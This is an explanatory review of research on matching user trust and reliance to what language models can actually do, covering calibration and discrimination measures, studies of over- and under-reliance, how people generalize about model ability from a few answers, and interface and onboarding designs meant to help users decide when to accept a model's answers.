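# Interfaces and Training Data for Matching User Trust to What Language Models Can Do

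## What it means for trust to match a model's competence

Large language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then write their own. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use to look up facts, draft documents and write code. The models are right about a great deal, but their wrong answers usually read just as fluently as their right ones, so users have to decide whether to believe each answer. Researchers have tried to make that decision easier by changing what users see on the screen and by changing the data and rewards from which a model learns to express confidence.

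*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief that cited six nonexistent cases, unaware that a language model had invented them. Suppose that the same lawyers then stop using the chatbot and spend an afternoon writing a routine letter that it would have drafted correctly. That is also a mistake, and advice to trust chatbots less would encourage it, even though the same advice would have helped with the brief.

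### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though people use "trust" to mean both believing a chatbot and doing what it suggests. Trust is a user's belief or attitude about how likely a model is to be right, and researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. Reliance is whether the user adopts the model's answer.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, in a review of research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. On its account, trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time and self-confidence also matter. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. The review gives examples of both too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned,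 and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who made decisions with AI advice, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not reveal whether people relied on the right advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, notes that features of a task can change how much people rely on an AI while the trust they report stays the same. Trust ratings still have some use. In experiments from 2026, Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often. But a remedy can change the ratings without changing behaviour, so studies need to measure behaviour.

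Over-reliance means adopting a model's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its answer when it is right and would have helped. Appropriate reliance means adopting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones.

Both errors are common. Shaw and Nave gave 238 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without telling the participants, they set the assistant to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random. People who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, since some people would presumably have fallen for the tempting answer without help. The 121 people who worked alone provide a better comparison. They solved 45.8% of the puzzles, against 31.5% for people whose assistant was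 set to give the wrong answer. People with the assistant were also about 12 points more confident in their answers on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the experimenters planted its errors, so the findings are about how people respond to an assistant's answers.

Under-reliance is clearest when people have already made up their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, mostly on AI systems that predict or classify (is this skin lesion cancerous, is this video fake) rather than chatbots. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Because the AI was right far more often than not, this tendency to keep their own answers lowered their accuracy.

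The 34% and the 92.7% are not comparable, because Berger and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement, whereas Shaw and Nave counted everyone who chose to ask. Agreement is poor evidence of reliance, since a user who already believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia does not rely on the chatbot that confirms it. Many experimenters therefore ask people for an answer first, then show the AI's advice, then let them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of their 22 studies. It isolates the influence of the advice, but it also makes people think before they ask, which chatbot users don't have to do.

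A deeper objection to scoring reliance by whether the answer turned out right is that it can count a sensible decision as a mistake. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, takes up an example from earlier work. A person gets 60% of some kind of question right and the AI gets 99.999% right. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on the one question in 100,000 that it gets wrong, the definition above calls that over-reliance, even though following the AI was plainly sensible. The objection is sound for single decisions. It has less force against rates over many decisions, provided that nobody aims for zero over-reliance. The realistic target is what a careful person could achieve with the information on the screen.

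The definitions also assume that an answer is either right or wrong and that the user accepts or rejects all of it, so they work best for factual questions. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these assumptions fit poorly with much of what people do with language models. A draft may have accurate facts but weak logic, a user may keep one paragraph and drop the rest, and career advice has no single correct answer.

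### One answer or a whole subject

A user may misjudge a particular answer from a model, or how good the model is at a whole kind of task. Lee and See's term "functional specificity" covers part of this. It means the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's separate functions. Users find such distinctions hard to draw with language models because one chat window handles tax questions, poems and computer code in the same tone. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this breadth can foster an illusion of universal competence.

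The levels call for different remedies. Suppose a model answers 48 of 50 questions correctly on European history, but only 22 of 50 on planning rules in small towns. Capability disclosure, meaning information about where a model does well or badly, could give users these results. A user who acted on them would accept every history answer and reject every planning answer. They would judge 76 of the 100 answers correctly: the 48 right ones on history and the 28 wrong ones on planning. But they would also reject 22 right answers on planning, and more information about the model's general record in that subject would not prevent this. For that, the user needs a clue about each answer, such as a confidence label or a source to check.

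*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same separation in statistical terms. A user has a prior belief about how often the AI is right and should update it after seeing a particular case. If the prior is wrong, showing the user the AI's past accuracy may correct it. If the prior is accurate but the user still follows the AI in the wrong cases, the cause may be a lack of effort or a poor display, and accuracy figures will not help.

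### Calibration and discrimination

In many experiments, users estimate how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call this estimate human confidence. Model confidence, which users do not normally see, is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Steyvers and colleagues found a gap between the two. Either kind of confidence can be good or bad in two separate respects.

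Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If a user is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers that they hold with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), we sort all $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. For each bin $B_m$, we take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. We then average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A perfect score is zero. Because the differences are absolute, a high ECE can mean too much confidence, too little, or a mixture.

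Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). With $N_r$ right answers, $N_w$ wrong ones, and $C$ for the confidence in each:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_r N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r}\sum_{j=1}^{N_w}\left[\mathbf{1}(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(C_i = C_j)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Steyvers and colleagues omit the term for ties from their formula, but ties matter a good deal when users give many answers the same rating.

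A user's trust can match a model's accuracy on average without helping them decide which answers to accept. In an extreme case, a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and a user rates every answer 70% likely to be right. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. But every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUC is 0.5, and the user can't tell which 30 answers to reject. A second user, who gives 65% to every right answer and 55% to every wrong one, is badly calibrated but much better off when deciding what to accept. Their ECE is 0.41, but their AUC is 1, and they could accept every right answer and reject every wrong one by using a 60% cutoff.

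### A warning that reduces over-reliance and makes decisions worse

If a user of the same model, with its 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, accepts 63 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, the acceptance rates are 90% and 80%, close to what Shaw and Nave observed. A decision is correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so this user makes 63 + 6 = 69 correct decisions, one fewer than if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

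Now the interface adds a general warning that the model makes mistakes, and the user becomes warier of all its answers. Compare that with a remedy that helps the user spot errors:

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Over-reliance | Correct decisions | Ratio of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 63 | 24 | 80% | 69 | 1.125 |
| General warning | 49 | 18 | 60% | 61 | 1.167 |
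| Better remedy | 63 | 12 | 40% | 81 | 2.25 |

The warning lowers the number of correct decisions from 69 to 61, because the user rejects 6 more wrong answers but also 14 more right ones. In a study that measured only over-reliance, the warning would look like a success, since that rate falls from 80% to 60%. The better remedy reduces the accepted wrong answers to 12 without reducing the accepted right ones, which raises correct decisions to 81.

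The last column, which divides the acceptance rate for right answers by the rate for wrong ones, can mislead. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) uses a similar measure, the appropriate reliance ratio, alongside others. Decisions get worse under the warning, yet the table's ratio rises from 90/80 to 70/60, because subtracting the same amount from both parts of a ratio above one increases it. A user who accepted just 7 right answers and 1 wrong one would score 3.0, higher than any ratio in the table, while making only 36 correct decisions.

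The simple difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is less easily distorted. It is 10 points both before and after the warning, so the user has become no better at telling right answers from wrong. If accepting counts as high confidence and rejecting as low, the AUC is 0.55 in both cases, compared with 0.75 for the better remedy. Guo and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. The warning changed how often the user followed the model, while the better remedy changed which answers they followed.

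Guo and colleagues also argue for measuring losses in payoffs, since errors differ in how much harm they do. That difference can justify a warning. The one in the example is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times (14 divided by 6) the damage of rejecting a right one. This may well be true when the answer is a drug dose, but it isn't in a pub quiz.

Whether a warning helps also depends on how often the model errs. A warning might lower acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 20 percentage points. If half the answers were wrong, users would reject as many additional right answers as wrong ones. With 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, they would reject 19 more right answers and only one more wrong one. Experimenters sometimes plant errors in about half the answers, as Shaw and Nave did, which makes a blanket warning look better than it would with a model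 that is usually right.

Many studies do not report over-reliance and under-reliance separately. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 studies reported over-reliance as a separate measure and only 8 reported under-reliance, though some of the others captured it by different means. Judging a remedy requires knowing whether users accept fewer wrong answers, whether they still accept right ones, and whether their decisions improve.

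## How people guess what a model can do from a few answers

People usually try a chatbot on a few questions and decide from the results what else to use it for. Someone who watches it tidy up an email may give it a contract next, although its work on the email is poor evidence of how well it handles contracts.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, called the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. They write it as $b(x \mid x', f)$, which is how likely a person thinks model $f$ is to answer question $x$ correctly after seeing its answer to a different question $x'$. People also make such guesses about each other. An MIT news article about the work, *Large language models don’t behave like people*, gives the example of a friend who often corrects other people's grammar, whom you might assume also writes good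 sentences without having checked.

### Why a better model can do worse in use

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. If $p(x)$ is the share of the benchmark that question $x$ makes up, and $t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's score is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x,f(x))$$

In everyday use there is no fixed set. People choose what to ask, and the choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace $p(x)$ with $h(x \mid f)$, the share of question $x$ among the questions that people give to this particular model:

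$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

If one model correctly answers every question that another does, and more, it can still be less accurate in use, even though it can't score lower on a benchmark. This is because people may ask it different questions.

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models, to which I have added numbers for illustration. Suppose there are 10 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The weaker model can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, gives it those 10 questions and gets 10 right answers. The same user sees the stronger model handle multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it all 30 questions. It gets 20 right, an accuracy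 of 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model.

The stronger model was less accurate here, but it gave the user twice as many right answers. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses $c$ points, the weaker model scores 10 and the stronger one $20 - 10c$. The stronger model is worse only if $c$ is above 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That is likely for an engineer's load calculation and unlikely for practice problems with solutions at the back of the book. A user who knew about the gap in single-variable calculus would have asked the stronger model 20 questions and got 20 right answers.

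Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models of this kind, as long as the stronger one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. Their proof supposes that people ask the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. No real user asks questions this way, so the proof shows that reversals can happen but not how often they do, which depends on how people generalize.

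### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey in which respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Respondents then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model. Its 16,347 questions came from two benchmarks. Exam-style questions on subjects from law to chemistry came from 57 tasks in MMLU. The rest came from 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that its creators picked because they were difficult for language models.

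In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most estimates did not change. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. They drew most of the next batch from the 10% of pairs that it ranked highest, retrained it on the new responses, and repeated this over seven stages. Including a final batch for testing, they collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks. This method is efficient, but it heavily over-represents pairs that change beliefs.

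People changed their estimates of what a model can do more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, and the survey responses show the same pattern. This isn't necessarily an overreaction, because an error is more informative than a correct answer if people expect the model to be right most of the time. The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. BERT predicted that seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about colour would not raise people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but that seeing it answer the colour question wrongly would often change their estimate. One respondent explained a revision by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

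People generalize consistently enough for a program to predict when their estimates will change. BERT had an AUC of 0.81, meaning an 81% chance of scoring a pair of questions that changed people's estimates higher than a pair that did not. A rule that used only whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised that to 0.69.

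GPT-4's AUC was only 0.64, and Vafa and colleagues suggested that larger models may have lost some of the information needed to predict how people generalize. The comparison is too uneven to support this, because BERT was trained on 18,480 survey responses, whereas GPT-4 was given ten examples in its prompt. Among the models trained on the survey, the larger version of Meta's Llama-2 did slightly better than the smaller one (0.79 against 0.76). The test questions also suited BERT. Two thirds came from the 1% of pairs that the selection procedure rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest from the 1% rated least likely. BERT's AUC would probably be lower on ordinary pairs, which are less clear-cut.

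### GPT-4's score when errors are costly

The next step was to see whether people's generalizations would be correct. Vafa and colleagues put 500 random pairs of questions to eight models. For each pair, they used BERT to estimate what a person would believe about the second question after seeing how the model did on the first, and compared this belief with whether the model got the second question right. The score for one pair is

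$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $b$ is the person's belief and $y$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. People earn credit for believing the model when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong, and $\alpha$ sets how much more the model's wrong answers count. The researchers divide the average by its highest possible value, so a perfect score is 1.

The weight $\alpha$ corresponds to a degree of caution. If an error costs 19 times as much as a right answer is worth, it makes sense to use a model only when it is at least 95% likely to be right, because the break-even point is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. These are the scores for five of the eight models, by that threshold:

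| Threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (70B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.396 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranks first of eight models at 50% and last at 99%, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, ranks first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are serious, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

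The bottom row is weak support for that conclusion. The gap between Alpaca and GPT-4 at 99% is only 0.013, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores. GPT-4 leads at 90%, and when the researchers repeated the analysis with cross-entropy, a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it also led at 95%. Under both rules, GPT-4 ranks last only at 99%, where a single error outweighs 99 right answers.

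The score also leaves out how many wrong answers a model gives, which a cautious user would care about. At 99%, wrong answers are weighted so heavily that the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. That is about 39% for Alpaca and a point or two lower for GPT-4. But dividing by the highest possible value removes the number of wrong answers from the calculation, so GPT-4 gets no credit for giving fewer of them. For example, a weak model might fail 60 of 100 questions and a strong one 20. If people believe 61% of the weak model's wrong answers and 63% of the strong model's, the strong model will score lower, even though people will fall for only about 13 of its errors, compared with 37 of the weak model's.

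No people took part in this step either, because BERT supplied the beliefs. The researchers had tested how well it predicts whether people change their estimates, and they filled in the size of the change from averages. Each belief was based on one observed answer, whereas a regular user sees hundreds. The survey named no model, so the beliefs also don't reflect reputation, and people who know they are using a weak model presumably expect less of it. All eight models date from 2023, so their ranking matters little now. The survey is more informative about people than about models, but Vafa and colleagues expect people's habits to change too as they get to know the technology.

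The paper's best evidence that people misjudge language models comes from a small comparison in the appendix. Respondents judged answers to high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, knowing that some came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy when they judged a human, but the relationship was much less clear when they judged a language model. Since respondents couldn't tell the two apart, they had to apply the same rule to both, and it fitted humans better. The comparison covers only two topics and the answers of 15 people, but it uses estimates that respondents actually gave.

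### Expecting a model to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for the misfit. When we judge a person's ability in mathematics, we assume that some problems are harder than others and that more able people can solve harder ones. We therefore expect someone who solves a hard equation to be able to add, and someone who can't add to fail at the equation. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people judge AI in the same way, based on how difficult tasks are for humans, and they call this habit human projection. In their model, a person perceives a task's difficulty for the AI as $\lambda\delta^H + (1-\lambda)\delta^A$, where $\delta^H$ is its difficulty for humans, $\delta^A$ is its real difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1.

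One study used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, and adults recruited online solved 67%. People did much worse on some problems than on others, but ChatGPT failed roughly one in five regardless of how hard people found them. The 911 people asked to predict its performance thought it would solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Their average estimate of 80% was close to the actual 82%, but they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

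Participants then learned how ChatGPT had done on one more problem. A success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard for humans, and a failure lowered them more if the problem was easy for them. Projection predicts both effects, though difficulty mattered about twice as much after successes as after failures.

Projection is a mistake only where human difficulty is a bad guide to which questions are difficult for the model. It was a bad guide for GPT-3.5 on these problems, but *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that, across several families of models, questions that are easy for people are also easier for the models. On this evidence, people are right to expect more errors on hard questions. However, making the models larger and training them to follow instructions had not produced a range of easy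 questions that users could safely trust them to answer.

People don't necessarily lose the habit with more experience. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78% of the blue problems, which were easy for people, and 23% of the green ones. The AI succeeded on 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who should do ten more of each colour. The best plan was to give humans the blue problems and the AI the green ones, but 34% of participants gave all 20 to the AI.

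That result came from a version in which the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" with no human features, only 15% of people gave it every problem, and the share who chose the best plan rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is notable that a change in presentation improved people's choice of which problems to hand over. The stakes were modest, since the best plan averages 14.4 successes out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving the AI every problem and 10.1 for giving it none.

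Projection can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some failed answers from Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot that is usually accurate. They chose real errors that other parents had rated as equally useless, and varied only how reasonable the errors seemed. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy gets no help from advice on where to install the seat or on the best baby food, but a person might make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw the reasonable errors, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Both groups were offered the same chatbot, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

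A newer experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found no clear effect of this kind on behaviour. The researchers showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. They planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid only a cent or two less than those who had seen errors on complex ones, a difference that could well be due to chance.

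The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five cents or more, so it doesn't rule out a small effect. Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them, so attitudes again shifted without a clear change in reliance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the errors were easy to learn because they all fell at one end of the scale. GPT-3.5's failures in mathematics were spread evenly over easy and hard problems, so people had no such pattern to notice. If that explanation is right, people can cope with a model that fails in ways humans don't, as long as it fails predictably.

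### Learning from many answers

In the diagram experiment, an increase from one error in ten to five in ten should have cut the value of an attempt by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Some participants may have blamed the failures on badly written instructions, but slow learning also occurs elsewhere.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. After each of ten answers per task, participants learned whether the assistant had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have from their own starting points under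 Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Estimates also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since a system that does one thing well may be better than average at others, and participants could not have known that these success rates had been set separately. Carrying estimates over is still risky when one chat window offers services of such different quality.

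The average also hides how people learn. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed the same data and found that 67% of the estimates had not changed after feedback. Those that did change moved almost as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Selecting only the estimates that moved makes the learning look stronger, however, so the result doesn't establish that people ignore most answers and learn properly from a few. An estimate can also stay the same because of rounding or boredom. This applies equally to the many unchanged estimates in the survey by Vafa and colleagues, some of which may hide small changes of opinion.

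Once people have learned where a system fails, a better version can make them perform worse. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a game that people played for money. In each round, an AI called Marvin judged whether an object was defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working it out themselves. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so players who accepted every answer broke even on average. To make money, they had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on objects that were both blue and square.

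Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. If the update only removed errors, so that Marvin still failed on small blue squares but not on large ones, players earned more. If it also introduced a new kind of error, they did worse than players who had kept the old version. This is firmer evidence of a reversal than the GPT-4 scores, because real players made the decisions and an error cost only four times what a right answer earned. It also narrows the claim, because players benefited when the update was better on every question, like the stronger model in the calculus example. The harm came from new errors where players had learned to trust Marvin. Marvin was a simulated classifier that failed according to a simple rule, so its weak spots were probably easier to learn than a chatbot's.

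### Helping people generalize better

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) gives a theoretical reason why better models may not solve the problem by themselves. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with unevenly spaced supports, where answers are reliable near the supports and risky between them. If spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span underfoot, averaged over the walk, is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the walk on the long ones. In the same way, a model can improve everywhere and remain just as uneven.

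In Gans's theory, people who know a model's weak spots benefit from it even when it is too unreliable to use blindly. Once the model is good enough to use blindly, knowing its weak spots adds less. How good it must be depends on how much harm an error would do, so a model will be good enough to recommend films blindly long before it is good enough to draft contracts that way.

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest teaching users to project less, or taking human expectations into account when training models. Vafa and colleagues propose interfaces that help people understand where a model performs well, for example by describing its strong and weak areas, and recommend measuring how these interfaces change people's generalizations. They did not test any such interface.

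## Telling users in advance what a model does well and badly

People misjudge a model when they judge it from a handful of answers, so developers could test it on thousands of questions and give users the results in advance. But a long list of scores would be hard to remember and apply. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that turns test results into advice. The software looks for groups of cases in which people use an AI too much or too little, writes a short description of each group, and teaches users the descriptions through examples, in training called "onboarding".

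### Finding the cases worth teaching

The software looks for cases where people use the AI badly, which are not always the cases where the AI makes mistakes. If an AI fails on foggy photographs but everyone already ignores it there, a lesson about fog is a waste of time. The researchers therefore need more than the AI's answers. They also record how people answer without the AI, and how often untrained people choose to use its answer when they can. The value of a rule for a group of cases $N$ is then

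$$G = \sum_{i \in N} \left[\ell(y_i, \text{usual}_i) - \ell(y_i, \text{rule}_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer to case $i$, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. "Usual" is the answer people reach through their existing habits, and "rule" is the one they reach by following the rule, which is either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". So $G$ is the number of mistakes the rule would prevent.

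Suppose the AI gets 85 of a group of 100 night photographs right, and unaided people get 60 right. If people use the AI on a random 20 of the photographs, they get 65 right, and following the rule "use the AI" for the whole group would prevent 20 mistakes. If they already use it on a random 80, they get 80 right, and following the rule would prevent only 5.

To find such groups, the software converts each case into a list of numbers called an embedding, in which similar cases get similar numbers. For photographs it uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same way, so that a picture of a highway at night ends up close to the words "highway at night". A group is a region of this space, made up of all the cases that satisfy

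$$\lVert w \circ (z - c) \rVert < \gamma$$

where $z$ is the embedding of the case together with the AI's answer, $c$ is the centre of the region and $\gamma$ is its radius. The weights $w$ make some features count more than others. Because $z$ includes the AI's answer, a rule can apply only when the AI gives a particular answer, such as "no traffic light".

For each of the two rules, the software searches for the centre, radius and weights of the region that would prevent the most mistakes. It keeps the better of the two results and searches again with that rule in place. A region must not be too small or too large, and the same action must be best for most of the cases in it. Where regions overlap, people follow the rule that most of those regions share, and outside all regions they act as they did before.

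### Turning regions into lessons

At this stage a region is only a set of numbers. To describe it in words, the software gives a language model captions of 15 examples from inside the region and 5 from outside, and prompts it to describe what distinguishes them. The software then tests the description by finding the outside example that fits it best and the inside example that fits it worst. It adds captions of both to the prompt and has the model write a new description.

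One region contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic, because captions mention cars only when there are some. After the software added the caption of a busy city street at night, among others, the description changed to a "clear and uncongested highway".

Before the lessons, users do a few practice cases and read a card about the AI. The card lists the AI's inputs and training data, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on several kinds of case. Each lesson starts with an example from one region. Users answer it with the AI's output in view, then learn whether they and the AI were right. They see the description of the region only after this feedback, along with advice to use or ignore the AI there, the accuracy of people and the AI, and a gallery of further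 examples. At the end, users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

### Lessons about traffic lights

In the first user study, people judged whether blurred photographs taken from a car showed a traffic light. The AI was an object detector, not a language model. The researchers used data from 25 people to find ten regions, then assigned 50 new people to each of four conditions, with 20 photographs per person. The second study used exam questions and GPT-3.5. These are the accuracy rates in both:

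| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the AI and on-screen advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With the AI, on-screen advice and lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the photographs, the lessons raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%, a statistically significant difference. People also pressed the button to use the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of photographs instead of 16.5%. That increase alone can't explain the gain, because the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. Using the AI on another 9% of photographs at random would have changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. People either got better at choosing when to use the AI or got better at spotting traffic lights.

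The second possibility is serious because each lesson includes practice with feedback. The researchers gave another group practice and feedback without the descriptions or advice, using examples from regions that a rival method had found. This group reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the task does not explain the whole gain. But the more important comparison is between the two kinds of lesson, which differed by 2.2 points. With 95% margins of error of about 2.5 and 2.7 points, that gap could easily be due to chance. The study shows that the full lessons helped, but not how much of the benefit came from telling people where the AI was weak. It also doesn't report over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

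Everyone in the study read the card, including the people who had no lessons, so the comparison does not measure the card's effect, although the card is the part a company could most easily publish. People who had only the card did no better with the AI than without it.

### Lessons about GPT-3.5

The exam questions are closer to what people ask chatbots. They came from 14 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. GPT-3.5 did much better than its average in five of these subjects and much worse in another five, so there were differences to teach. Participants saw GPT-3.5's answer with a one-sentence explanation. After seven lessons, they were no more accurate than people without lessons (74.4% against 75.0%), and both groups used the AI's answer about 40% of the time.

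On-screen advice to use or ignore the AI seemed to do harm. People who got the advice without lessons scored about 5 points lower and took 6 seconds longer per question, though the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the lessons failed. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than the participants, and its explanations sometimes showed uncertainty, which already warned people about some errors. I think the first reason matters more, because learning that a model is weak in a subject helps only people who have something better to turn to. A participant who knew less about the subject than GPT-3.5 could only guess, despite the warning. Outside the experiment, people could look the answer up or ask an expert, so the study may understate the value of such warnings. But newer models are further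 ahead of most people on exam questions, which leaves fewer cases where users should prefer their own answers.

### Letting people choose where a model may act

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried a version in which people found for themselves where the model was reliable. They recruited 240 crowdworkers to act as moderators of online comments, helped by a program that labelled comments as toxic or harmless. Participants searched the comments for keywords, saw how the program had labelled the results, and chose at least ten words. The program could then report a comment only if it contained one of those words. A control group wrote simpler rules, of a kind many moderators already use, that reported every comment containing a certain word.

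The advantage of combining a keyword rule with the program is clearest for a word like "you". A rule that reported every comment containing "you" would be useless, but the program was good at detecting when the word was part of a personal attack. Moderators could therefore let the program act on comments containing "you" without trusting it on all comments.

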